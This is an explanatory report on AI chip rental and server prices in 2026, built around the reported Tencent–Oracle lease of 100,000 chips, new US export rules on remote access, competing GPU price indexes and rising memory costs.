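# AI chip prices in 2026 and the Tencent–Oracle lease

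## What was reported about the lease, and why did chip prices come into it?

Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat, reportedly agreed to rent about 100,000 AI chips from the American cloud company Oracle for five years, for about $7 billion. AI chips are processors for training and running AI models. The Financial Times first reported the lease on 30 September 2026, and on 4 November it reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease under pressure from the Trump administration. Neither company has publicly confirmed the deal or its cancellation.

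Rents for AI chips were rising when the story appeared. Companies seldom publish what they pay for chips in bulk, so the reported terms are useful evidence about prices even if the lease doesn't last its full term.

### Chips, and how companies pay for them

Most of the AI chips that companies rented in 2026 were graphics processors, or GPUs, from the American firm Nvidia. GPUs were first made to draw video game images quickly, but they also suit AI models because they can do many small calculations at once. Nvidia releases a new generation every couple of years, and customers keep renting the old ones long afterwards. The oldest still in wide use is the A100. After it came the H100 and then the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The next generation is Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, large systems that combine the same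 chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. Vera Rubin follows Blackwell. Discussions of prices mention the H100 most often because people in the trade use its rent as a benchmark.

A company that buys chips pays for them once, but it also has to arrange a building, electricity, networking and staff, and it bears the loss if newer chips make its own less valuable. If it rents instead, a cloud provider takes on all of that and the company pays for what it uses. Usage is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour, so a customer who runs 1,000 chips for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours.

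What a GPU-hour costs depends a good deal on what the customer commits to:

- The on-demand price is the posted rate for chips without a commitment. The customer can stop at any time.
- The spot price is a changing rate for spare capacity. It is usually lower, because the provider may take the chips back at short notice.
- The contract price is a rate that two companies negotiate privately for a fixed term, usually between a few months and five years. The customer often makes a prepayment, handing over a share of the total before using the chips.

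Outsiders rarely see contract prices, but if they know a contract's total value, the number of chips and the number of hours in the term, they can divide the value by chips times hours to get an implied hourly price per chip.

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out AI chips alongside storage, databases and other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, rent out AI chips and do little else. Oracle doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is an old database company with a smaller general cloud business than Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and it has been expanding fast into AI.

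### The reported terms

Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, summarised what the Financial Times had found. The chips were in several Oracle data centres in South-East Asia. Tencent was paying about 30% of the value upfront, which Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, put at roughly $2.1 billion, and the rest over the five-year lease. It was Tencent's largest overseas lease with a US cloud provider. Tencent's executives had said that new computing capacity would go first to training bigger versions of Hunyuan, the company's family of AI models, and then to running them. Tencent's cloud business might later rent some of it out.

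All of this rests on the Financial Times and its anonymous sources, "people familiar with the matter". There were two of them, according to an article of 1 October on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Reuters' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026), the first article to relay the report, contained one sentence of news and a warning that the agency could not immediately verify it. Dina's article carries a similar warning. The later articles repeat the Financial Times without adding another source, so their number doesn't make the story more reliable. Still, the newspaper gave specific figures, and no denial from either company has surfaced.

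The price is hard to judge without knowing the type of chip and when the lease was signed. Neither company has named the chip, and Patrizio pointed out that Oracle rents out processors from both Nvidia and its rival AMD, so even the manufacturer is uncertain. Dina wrote that Tencent signed "this year", which could mean any time from January to September, and rents changed between those months.

Tencent may have signed the lease by the end of June, though this is an inference from second-hand reports. RYT9, citing the Financial Times, reported that the lease had reduced Tencent's free cash flow (the cash its operations bring in, less what it spends on buildings and equipment) in the second quarter. Dina put the quarter's figure at minus 13.8 billion yuan, or about minus $2.06 billion, and reported that Tencent's finance chief, John Lo, blamed heavy spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments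 for computing power. Lo did not name Oracle, but if the Oracle prepayment was among them, Tencent had signed by the end of the quarter.

### Why Tencent looked abroad

Tencent could not simply buy these chips and install them in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, has been tightening limits on sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. For most of that time, the limits covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a cloud. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips located in the United States or a third country,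 even if selling it those chips in China was illegal.

Several did so before the Oracle lease. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States. Tencent had already turned to Datasection, a Japanese neocloud with about 15,000 Blackwell chips. Benzinga reported that Tencent had contracted for most of the first batch for three years, and Wccftech put the value of Tencent's contracts there at more than $1.2 billion. The Oracle deal would have involved several times as many chips.

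Beijing also restricted purchases. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* reports that Washington had at one point cleared selected Chinese firms to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. But China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved server orders case by case and let in far fewer. By the summer of 2026 Tencent had received roughly 10,000. The Oracle lease would have given it access to ten times that number without the commission's approval.

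The Financial Times described the leased chips as unavailable in China, which fits almost any advanced Nvidia chip. They may have been Blackwell or something newer, but they could also have been H200s if Tencent signed in the first half of the year. H200s were close to unobtainable in China at that time, and the H200 deliveries followed months of deadlock.

### The cancellation and the new export rule

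The Financial Times reported on 4 November that US officials had gone to Oracle with concerns about the deal. Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, adds that Reuters could not immediately verify this either, and that Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions. Tencent was also under pressure at home, where senior officials from Guangdong, its home province, visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. Stan (2026), in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*, linked the news to a Financial Times report from the day before that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their capacity.

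It isn't known what happened to the prepayment or whether Tencent had begun using any of the chips. None of the reports gives price as a reason for the cancellation.

The law then still allowed leases of this kind. Less than two weeks later, BIS released a rule that largely blocked them, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. Technically, the rule applies to the hardware. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.

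The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold, less than one per cent of the number of chips in the Tencent lease. Spreading the chips over several sites would not necessarily have avoided the threshold, because the rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole. Even if counted separately, a handful of sites sharing 100,000 chips would each have been far above it.

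BIS also added licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it sees as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The first four are in South-East Asia, where Oracle was to house Tencent's chips. Morrison Foerster note an exclusion for qualifying customers with American headquarters, which might cover Oracle's own purchases. But they list it under the country requirement, and it is not clear that it would free Oracle from needing a licence to serve Tencent.

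So by December 2026 the October coverage was out of date in saying that US rules allow overseas cloud leases, at least for leases of this size. The new control does not cover small rentals. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary dated 5 December of work by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. It also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that providers or customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. In the rule, BIS also made assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers, but Morrison Foerster call those assertions contestable.

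### "Despite climbing prices"

Chip prices became part of the coverage on 5 October, five days after the first report, when the hardware site Tom's Hardware published *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026). The headline went on to say "despite climbing prices". Reuters and Dina had reported the terms without comparing them with market rents. The word "despite" is therefore a journalist's interpretation, and there is no sign that it came from Tencent, Oracle or the people who spoke to the Financial Times.

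The phrase described the market fairly. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) relayed in the spring that H100 rents there had risen 20%–30% since the previous October. On its own, the phrase suggests a simple story in which computing power was getting more expensive and Tencent wanted it badly enough to sign a five-year lease anyway.

But Downing also estimated, in the same headline, that the hourly cost was 43% below standard H100 rental rates. The reported terms do work out to only about $1.60 per GPU-hour. That makes it hard to say Tencent accepted a high price, and the discount looks even odder if the chips were Blackwells, which are newer and faster than the H100. Oracle would have been committing 100,000 scarce chips until the early 2030s, in a rising market, for much less than the standard rate on an older model.

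## How far did rental prices rise in 2026?

Renting an H100, H200 or B200 cost more in autumn 2026 than in January. On the measures that showed a change, the H100's rental price rose by roughly 35% to 40%. Prices for newer chips rose much faster, and on one index the B200's more than doubled in about six weeks that spring.

It's hard to be more exact because no official price exists. Most rentals are under private contracts, so several firms estimate the market price from sources such as websites, completed deals, or what buyers and sellers tell them. Their figures for the same chip in the same month can differ by a third or more. In early 2026, of two H100 price indexes published by the same firm, one stayed flat while the other rose steeply.

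### Where the figures come from

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud companies post on their websites, which are the easiest to collect. It covers 17 chip models across dozens of providers. The index takes the median price for each provider and then the median of those, so a provider with fifty listings counts no more than a provider with one. It excludes privately negotiated prices. Listings can also stay up after the chips are no longer available. On 5 November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings.

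Posted prices also tend to lag the market. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) explains that providers usually keep their on-demand price fixed as demand grows, and raise it only once all their chips are rented and look likely to stay rented. A chart of posted prices is therefore flat for months and then jumps, often after private contract prices have already risen.

An index of completed rentals avoids this problem because it uses prices that customers paid. Ornn, a data company, describes its Compute Price Index as a "settled" hourly price on the site where it published *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026). Tunguz (2026), a technology investor who follows Ornn's figures, treats them as a measure of the spot market and estimates that contract prices follow about 90 days later. However, a transaction index can only include deals its publisher knows about, and very large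 private leases are probably the least likely to be among them.

Silicon Data publishes a competing family of daily indexes. One of them, the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, tracks what AI companies charge for processing text, and the others cover rents for the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300. For the A100 and H100, Silicon Data keeps neoclouds and hyperscalers in separate series, which is sensible because their prices are so far apart. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists an H100 at $3.99 an hour from the neocloud Lambda and $11.06 from Google. An average of the two groups would depend mostly on how many of each are in the sample.

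Private contract prices can only be learned by asking, so SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Its headline figure for one-year H100 contracts matches the midpoint of that range. The prices assume that the customer prepays 25%. SemiAnalysis argues that contracts of six months or longer make up most of the market, and that one-year deals react fastest when supply gets tight because they take in new demand from customers other than AI labs and overflow from large buyers. It collects prices for terms of up to five years, but only the one-year H100 series is free. There is no comparable public series for five-year leases like Tencent's.

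SemiAnalysis also blends these kinds of evidence into one number. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the firm collects prices every hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, reduces each provider's prices to one, and takes a mean weighted toward hyperscalers. It rejects implausible jumps and temporarily carries an old price forward if a source stops supplying data. For the H100 alone, it adds the contract survey, phasing in each new result so that the index doesn't jump once a month. SemiAnalysis does not publish the exact weights.

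Almost everyone who measures these prices has a financial interest in them. SemiAnalysis sells its fuller data to institutions and also helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it checks its survey partly against deals it arranged itself. Ornn and Silicon Data sell data too, including forward curves, which are estimates of future rents. Bank of America and Citi have invested in Silicon Data. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but the companies probably sell more subscriptions when prices are volatile. SemiAnalysis reported falling prices in November as readily as it had reported a shortage in March, which counts in its favour.

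*標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reported that S&P Global's Platts business, known for benchmark prices in oil, gas and electricity, launched 16 daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 on 1 December 2026. Each chip has an on-demand and an interruptible price, both quoted per GPU-hour and per million tokens (the fragments of text that models produce). The assessments began too late to settle disagreements about 2026 prices, and traders and cloud companies have yet to adopt them.

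### October 2025 to May 2026

SemiAnalysis puts the low point for one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025. Prices had been falling since 2023, and most people in the trade expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. The midpoint of the survey range was still only about $1.78 in January 2026, but it rose to roughly $2.08 in February and $2.35 in March. SemiAnalysis reported a total rise of almost 40%, and nearly all of it came within those two months.

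One-year H100 rents rose much more slowly in April. They ranged from $2.10 to $2.70, and the $2.40 midpoint was just 2% above March. The small increase was consistent with SemiAnalysis's late-March view that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall.

Chips were also hard to rent. The SemiAnalysis table lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February, and the firm found the same for every other type of chip. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order for this market, half the providers it asked had none. Customers who already held on-demand chips wouldn't give them up, and some renters were dividing their clusters and subletting them. SemiAnalysis also found H100 customers renewing at the same rate they had signed two or three years before, although the hardware's value was assumed to fall steadily in financial models.

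In these conditions, a published price can be a poor guide to what a new customer would pay. If a provider lists the H100 at $2.50 an hour but has none available, someone who needs one tomorrow has to pay whatever another renter will accept to give one up. In an extreme case from the same weeks, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market.

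Ornn's index for the B200 was $2.31 in early March. Tunguz recorded $4.95 in late April, a rise of 114%. He also noted that the B200's premium over the older H200 had widened from $0.28 to $1.80, which would put the H200 at about $3.15. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had more than doubled since September 2025, and some providers were still renting out B200s for close to the price of an H200.

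The 114% rise looks larger because of its starting date. The B200 entered the rental market in September 2025 at a clear premium over the H200, but supply then grew rapidly and the premium had nearly disappeared by November. Tunguz's April figure of $1.80 roughly matched the premium at launch, so at least some of the spring surge was a recovery from the B200's winter decline. Increases in the H100's price since October 2025 call for the same caution, because that month was its lowest point.

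The B200's rental price kept rising through May. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), citing a CNBC report, puts the peak in Ornn's data at $6.11 on 30 May, which was 165% above early March.

### Summer and the posted increases

The June figures were lower, and traders on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events, doubted that the B200 would return to its May high. They seem to have been wrong, since the median posted price for a B200 in Sarı's index was $7.99 by early November. Sarı's index uses a different measure from Ornn's, but Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, also reports that B200 rental prices rose 48% between late August and late November, even after some decline from their peak.

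Rental prices surged twice in 2026, with a pause in early summer. Only the second surge showed up on price lists. Providers that had left their posted rates unchanged during the spring shortage, or had still been cutting them in 2025, began raising them between August and October.

| Provider and product | Chip | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, on-demand (from 1 October) | H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | +17% |
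| | H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | +20% |
| | B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | +19% |
| | B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | +21% |
| AWS Capacity Blocks, US regions (August to October) | H100 | $5.19 | $5.97 | +15% |
| Runpod Secure Cloud (August to October) | H100 | $3.29 | $3.99 | +21% |
| Lambda, eight-chip machine (2025 to October 2026) | H100 | $2.99 | $3.99 | +33% |
| CoreWeave, eight-chip machine (2025 to October 2026) | H100 | $6.16 | $6.16 | none |

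The Nebius figures come from 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a news item of 17 September, and the rest from IntuitionLabs, which checked the providers' price lists on 10 October. Nebius gave two weeks' notice of the increase. It also raised its prices for ordinary processors by 25% and for the memory attached to them by about 41%.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Capacity Blocks, which are reservations that customers pay for in advance. In August they were cheaper outside the United States, at $4.72 per H100-hour. By October AWS charged $5.97 in every region it listed, an increase of about 26% for regions outside the United States.

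CoreWeave kept its rate at $6.16, but that was already more than 50% above Lambda's new rate, so it may have had less need to raise it. Some of the largest clouds also left their prices unchanged. Microsoft's posted H100 rates date from December 2023 and March 2024, before either of 2026's surges, and range from $6.98 to $12.29 depending on the machine. Oracle's posted H100 rate was $10.00. Hardly anyone renting in bulk would pay these rates. Even on Microsoft's own list, the single-chip machine that cost $6.98 on demand was $1.29 on the spot market on 10 October, for customers willing to risk losing access to it.

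Customers who need many chips working together don't necessarily get a lower posted rate. Lambda listed clusters of 16 or more H100s at $5.54 to $6.16 per GPU-hour for terms between two weeks and a year, while its eight-chip machine cost $3.99 per GPU-hour with no commitment.

The Financial Times first reported the Tencent lease on 30 September, the day before the Nebius increase took effect. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) provides the best evidence of what people were paying around then. On 16 October, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, down 1.8% from a week earlier and up 4.6% from a month earlier. Those changes imply prices of about $2.62 in mid-September and $2.79 on 9 October. If EconoTimes' unnamed index is a fair sample, an H100 rented for between $2.60 and $2.80 an hour when the lease became public.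 The B200 cost far more, though the evidence for that date is thinner and comes mainly from price lists such as Nebius's.

### The late-autumn falls

The B300's rental price started falling first. Parekh reports that it fell 24% on Ornn's index between mid-October and late November. The H200 had fallen 16% from its recent peak, and the B200 had fallen about 9% since early November.

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told clients it was seeing "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", with SpaceX as its first example. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also runs large AI data centres and rents out chips in them. It had cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips for smaller customers from about $15 to $15.50 to between $10 and $12, about what its biggest tenants, such as Google and the AI company Anthropic, were already paying. The cut of 20% to 35% mostly removed a surcharge that SpaceX had been able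 to put on small orders while nobody else had stock, so it was less a sign of a market in trouble than its size suggests.

Owners of older chips had more reason to worry. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, about 23% below the $6.53 that Parekh gives as the going rate.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) also shows the B300 falling that same week, but it shows increases for other chips. In the seven days to 28 November, the H100 rose 2.1%, the B200 rose 4.7%, and the H200 rose 14.7% to $6.88.

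By the turn of the month the trade press was reporting surplus hardware. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* added that brokers were seeing AI start-ups quietly trying to sublet capacity. Brokers are well placed to notice this, but they also profit when chips change hands, and their accounts of a few start-ups don't show how much capacity is involved. SemiAnalysis had treated subletting as a symptom of shortage in March, whereas some of the sellers in December appear to have rented more than they needed.

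These falls reversed only part of the year's gains. On 30 November, Phillips (2026) used Silicon Data's figures to report in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents had risen over the year. The price of AI tokens had fallen.

The table below lists the main price readings in dollars per GPU-hour. Comparing prices across a row is safer than comparing them down a column, because most rows measure different things.

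| Date | Measure | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 1.70 | | | |
| January 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 1.78 | | | |
| Early March | Ornn index (Tunguz) | | | 2.31 | |
| March | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 | | | |
| April | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 2.40 | | | |
| Late April | Ornn index (Tunguz) | | 3.15 | 4.95 | |
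| 30 May | Ornn index (TechNews) | | | 6.11 | |
| September | Nebius, posted (钛媒体) | 3.85 | 4.50 | 7.15 | 7.85 |
| 1 October | Nebius, posted (钛媒体) | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | | | |
| 12–18 October | Median advertised price (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | | | |
| Early November | Median posted price (Sarı) | 3.92 | 4.61 | 7.99 | 9.32 |
| 28 November | "Implied" price (EconoTimes) | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 | 10.85 |

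### Why the measures disagree

SemiAnalysis's own H100 price series moved in opposite directions. Its one-year contract price rose almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while its composite fell about 1%, from $2.84 in October to $2.82 in January and $2.80 in March.

The composite includes the contract survey, so the survey's 65-cent rise should have pushed the composite up. The survey may carry little weight, or the prices collected from websites may have slipped over the same months. Hyperscalers count for more in the composite, and their H100 prices are the least responsive in the market, although SemiAnalysis tries to choose sources whose prices move. On-demand chips were also sold out from February, so the composite may include some prices at which nobody could rent chips.

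In October 2025, a customer who committed to an H100 for a year paid about 40% less than the composite price, but by March 2026 the discount was only 16%. The SemiAnalysis figures are therefore consistent with a market where the headline rate for an H100 barely moved and providers stopped giving large discounts for longer commitments. A company that had always rented by the hour might have seen no increase, provided it kept its chips, while one renewing a one-year contract would have noticed the increase immediately.

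The two October figures for the H100, $2.74 and $3.53, are easier to reconcile. EconoTimes warned that they aren't directly comparable. The higher figure is what 34 providers were asking of any customer. The lower is what neocloud customers paid, and its method gives more weight to large rentals, which usually get better terms. A 29% gap is about what one would expect in any business where big customers negotiate.

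For newer chips, by contrast, posted prices were lower than reported market rates. Sarı's median posted price for an H200 in November was $4.61, while Parekh gives the market rate as $6.53. The posted medians for the B200 and B300 were each about $1.50 below EconoTimes' late-November figures. Customers don't normally pay more than the list price, so the most likely explanation is the one SemiAnalysis gave in the spring, that many listings showed old prices for chips that were out of stock. H200 listings in Sarı's data ranged from $2.09 to $13.78, and probably few chips were rented at the lowest price.

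The EconoTimes figures for November are somewhat doubtful because the article calls them "implied" prices without naming the index or explaining what they are implied from. If they come from contracts for future delivery, they would reflect traders' expectations as well as current rents. That might explain why the H200 rose 14.7% in a week when others were reporting a cooldown, though a partial rebound after a steep fall could also explain it.

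Differences between chips can also look like differences between indexes. A chart by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), based on Ornn's data, shows the H200 up 160% since January and the H100 up only 35%, so figures for "the rise in GPU rents" from this one dataset can differ by a factor of four or more depending on the chip. Although the two chips are closely related, other evidence also points to a large gap. In EconoTimes' figures, the H200 was more than twice the H100's price in late November, and the H200 had to double from Ornn's implied $3.15 in late April to reach $6.53.

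The 35% rise for the H100 matches the rise in SemiAnalysis's contract survey between January and April. The periods differ, so the match is partly luck. If Ornn's H100 price ended near $2.75 or $3.00, it must have started the year at about $2.00 to $2.20, while SemiAnalysis's composite was $2.82 in January. Much of the dispute over whether H100 prices rose at all in 2026 may come from this difference in starting prices.

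A report in May found that small providers' prices were falling, even though Ornn's B200 index reached its high that month. Prices at the cheap end of the market can move differently from the rest. Runpod raised its H100 price by 21% in its Secure Cloud, but the lowest H100 rate in its cheaper Community Cloud was $1.99 in October 2026, the same as in 2025. On the marketplace Vast.ai, IntuitionLabs found an H100 for $1.68 from an unverified host. A hobbyist can use a chip like that, but a company training a large model needs thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them, which a marketplace of spare machines can't supply.

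### How much of the rise is solid

Every kind of evidence suggests that rental prices rose more for newer chips than for the H100. Ornn's data shows this, and Nebius's increases differ slightly in the same direction, at 17% for the H100 and 21% for the B300. In Sarı's index, the median posted price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Part of the larger increase comes from expensive new models joining the group, and both groups include cheaper graphics cards, but the difference is too large for these factors to explain fully.

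It is also safe to say that committed H100 capacity became more expensive in early 2026, that posted prices at several neoclouds and at AWS had also risen by October, and that Blackwell rental prices had fallen from their highs by the end of November but were still above their March level. Posted prices at CoreWeave and Microsoft did not rise, and neither did the SemiAnalysis composite for the H100 in the spring. None of the three is good evidence against a rise, since CoreWeave and Microsoft rarely change their list prices and the composite relies on similar list prices.

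The size of the increase is much less certain. H100 prices were flat on the composite up to March, but rose about 40% on one-year contracts over the same months and 33% on Lambda's price list since 2025. B200 prices rose 114% from March to April, or 165% from March to May, but the March price was unusually low. Extending the calculation to EconoTimes' $9.52 in November would give a fourfold rise, but that figure is unreliable because it combines two indexes that may not measure the same thing.

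The "standard" H100 rate that early coverage of the Tencent lease used as a benchmark is just as ambiguous. In October 2026 it could mean $2.74 for a completed rental, $3.53 for a typical advertised rental, or $10.00 on Oracle's own price list. By any of these measures, rent had risen less for the H100 than for the other chips.

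## How far did the price of buying AI chips and servers rise?

AI servers also became more expensive to buy in 2026, mostly because of memory. The contract price of ordinary computer memory nearly doubled in the first quarter, and by autumn it was probably about three and a half times its level at the end of 2025. The effect on the price of complete AI systems is less clear, because Nvidia doesn't publish what it charges for them. The best-reported increase, of more than 15%, applies only to systems shipped from early 2027.

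### What a buyer pays for

Companies that build large AI data centres seldom buy individual chips. Nvidia's main product in 2026 was a rack, a tall cabinet in which 72 GPUs work as one machine. The GB300 is one of these racks, from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell family. Its successor, the VR200, contains Vera processors and Rubin GPUs. TrendForce expected the GB300 to lead Nvidia's rack shipments in 2026 and the VR200 to take over during 2027, according to 界面's *机构：英伟达AI机柜产品世代交替，预估2027年NVL72产值贡献可突破7100亿美元* (2026).

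A rack needs several kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside each GPU and feeds it data very quickly. It is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. The rack's general-purpose processors (CPUs) use a slower, low-power DRAM called LPDDR5X, while most other servers use DDR5. Drives made of NAND flash provide permanent storage.

The investment bank Bernstein priced a VR200 rack part by part in June 2026. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, gives the main lines:

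| Part | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs, at about $55,000 each | $3.96m |
| 36 Vera CPUs, at about $5,000 each | $0.18m |
| HBM | $1.09m |
| LPDDR5X | $0.80m |
| Storage drives | $1.28m |
| Networking | $1.27m |
| Cooling | $0.16m |
| Power supply | $0.15m |
| Whole rack, with smaller items | about $9.1m |

The buyer also needs somewhere to put the rack. Bernstein's figures for land, buildings and electrical equipment come to roughly another $4.2m per rack.

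Much of the money is profit for Nvidia. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so a product it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. The companies that assemble the racks earn far less. 3DTested describes their margins on Vera Rubin systems as tight.

These layers of profit explain why figures for memory's share of the cost differ so much. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts memory at about 62% of the cost of a Vera Rubin "Superchip" (one CPU and two GPUs), up from 53% for Grace Blackwell. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 26% for a whole rack, up from 9%. The first figure appears to be a share of what Nvidia pays for parts, and the second a share of what the customer pays.

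### Estimating prices that Nvidia keeps private

Nvidia has never confirmed a list price for its 72-GPU racks, 3DTested notes. Most go to a few very large customers, who negotiate in bulk and usually buy through a contract manufacturer. Analysts therefore estimate a price for each part and add up the prices, as Bernstein did. The result depends heavily on which month's memory prices they use.

Longport dates Morgan Stanley's estimates to 22 May 2026 and says they are for racks bought from contract manufacturers. The last column below is the price of the whole rack divided by 72, so it includes a share of the CPUs, memory, networking and cooling.

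| System | Estimate | Price per rack | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | Morgan Stanley, May | just under $4m | about $55,000 |
| VR200 | Morgan Stanley, May | $7.8m | about $108,000 |
| VR200 | Bernstein, June | $9.1m | about $126,000 |

Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein blamed the gap between the two VR200 figures on "stale memory prices" in the lower one. That may not fully explain the gap. Bernstein and Morgan Stanley both start from $55,000 per GPU, but accounts of Morgan Stanley's estimate differ on whether its memory cost includes HBM. If the $55,000 already covers the HBM, Bernstein's total may count some of it twice.

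None of these estimates covers an H100 or an ordinary eight-chip B200 server. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Fortune, says only that Nvidia charges "tens of thousands of dollars per chip". A B200 system probably cost less per chip than a GB300 rack because the B200 is an earlier, slower Blackwell chip, and an H100 system probably cost even less.

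The jump from $4m to $7.8m is between two different products, and the newer one contains far more hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* puts the memory in a VR200 rack at about $2m, which is 435% more than in a GB300 (the 485% in the headline looks like a slip). But the VR200's original design had 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X and about $1m of flash storage, while the earlier GB200 rack had 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X and almost no flash. So a good part of the 435% increase comes from extra memory, and the rest comes from higher prices.

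The VR200 is also faster, with 3.5 times the peak speed of a Blackwell rack on a common type of AI calculation, according to Bernstein. Even at $9.1m, it would cost about 35% less per unit of peak speed than a $4m GB300. Computing power would therefore have become cheaper in 2026 for a company that could wait for Vera Rubin, although each rack cost twice as much.

It would be better to compare the price of the same GB300 rack in January and October, but the estimates don't go back that far. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) still put the price of a GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) rack at about $4m in July. That is consistent with a stable price over the early summer, though the July figure may just repeat the May one.

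### The rise in memory prices

Memory prices had been rising for several quarters before they began to climb steeply in January. SemiAnalysis estimated that first-quarter contract prices were on track to reach about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5.

Prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) kept rising, but at a slower pace. They rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter and were projected to rise 58% to 63% in the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*. TrendForce forecast another 13% to 18% for the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). It expected 10% to 15% for the fourth, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported in October.

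Compounding these figures puts the contract price at 3.4 to 3.8 times its end-2025 level in the third quarter and 3.7 to 4.3 times in the fourth. Most of the inputs are forecasts, so the multiples are approximate. Flash storage prices have risen further, though over a longer period. Bernstein calculated that NAND prices in May 2026 were roughly eleven times their April 2023 low.

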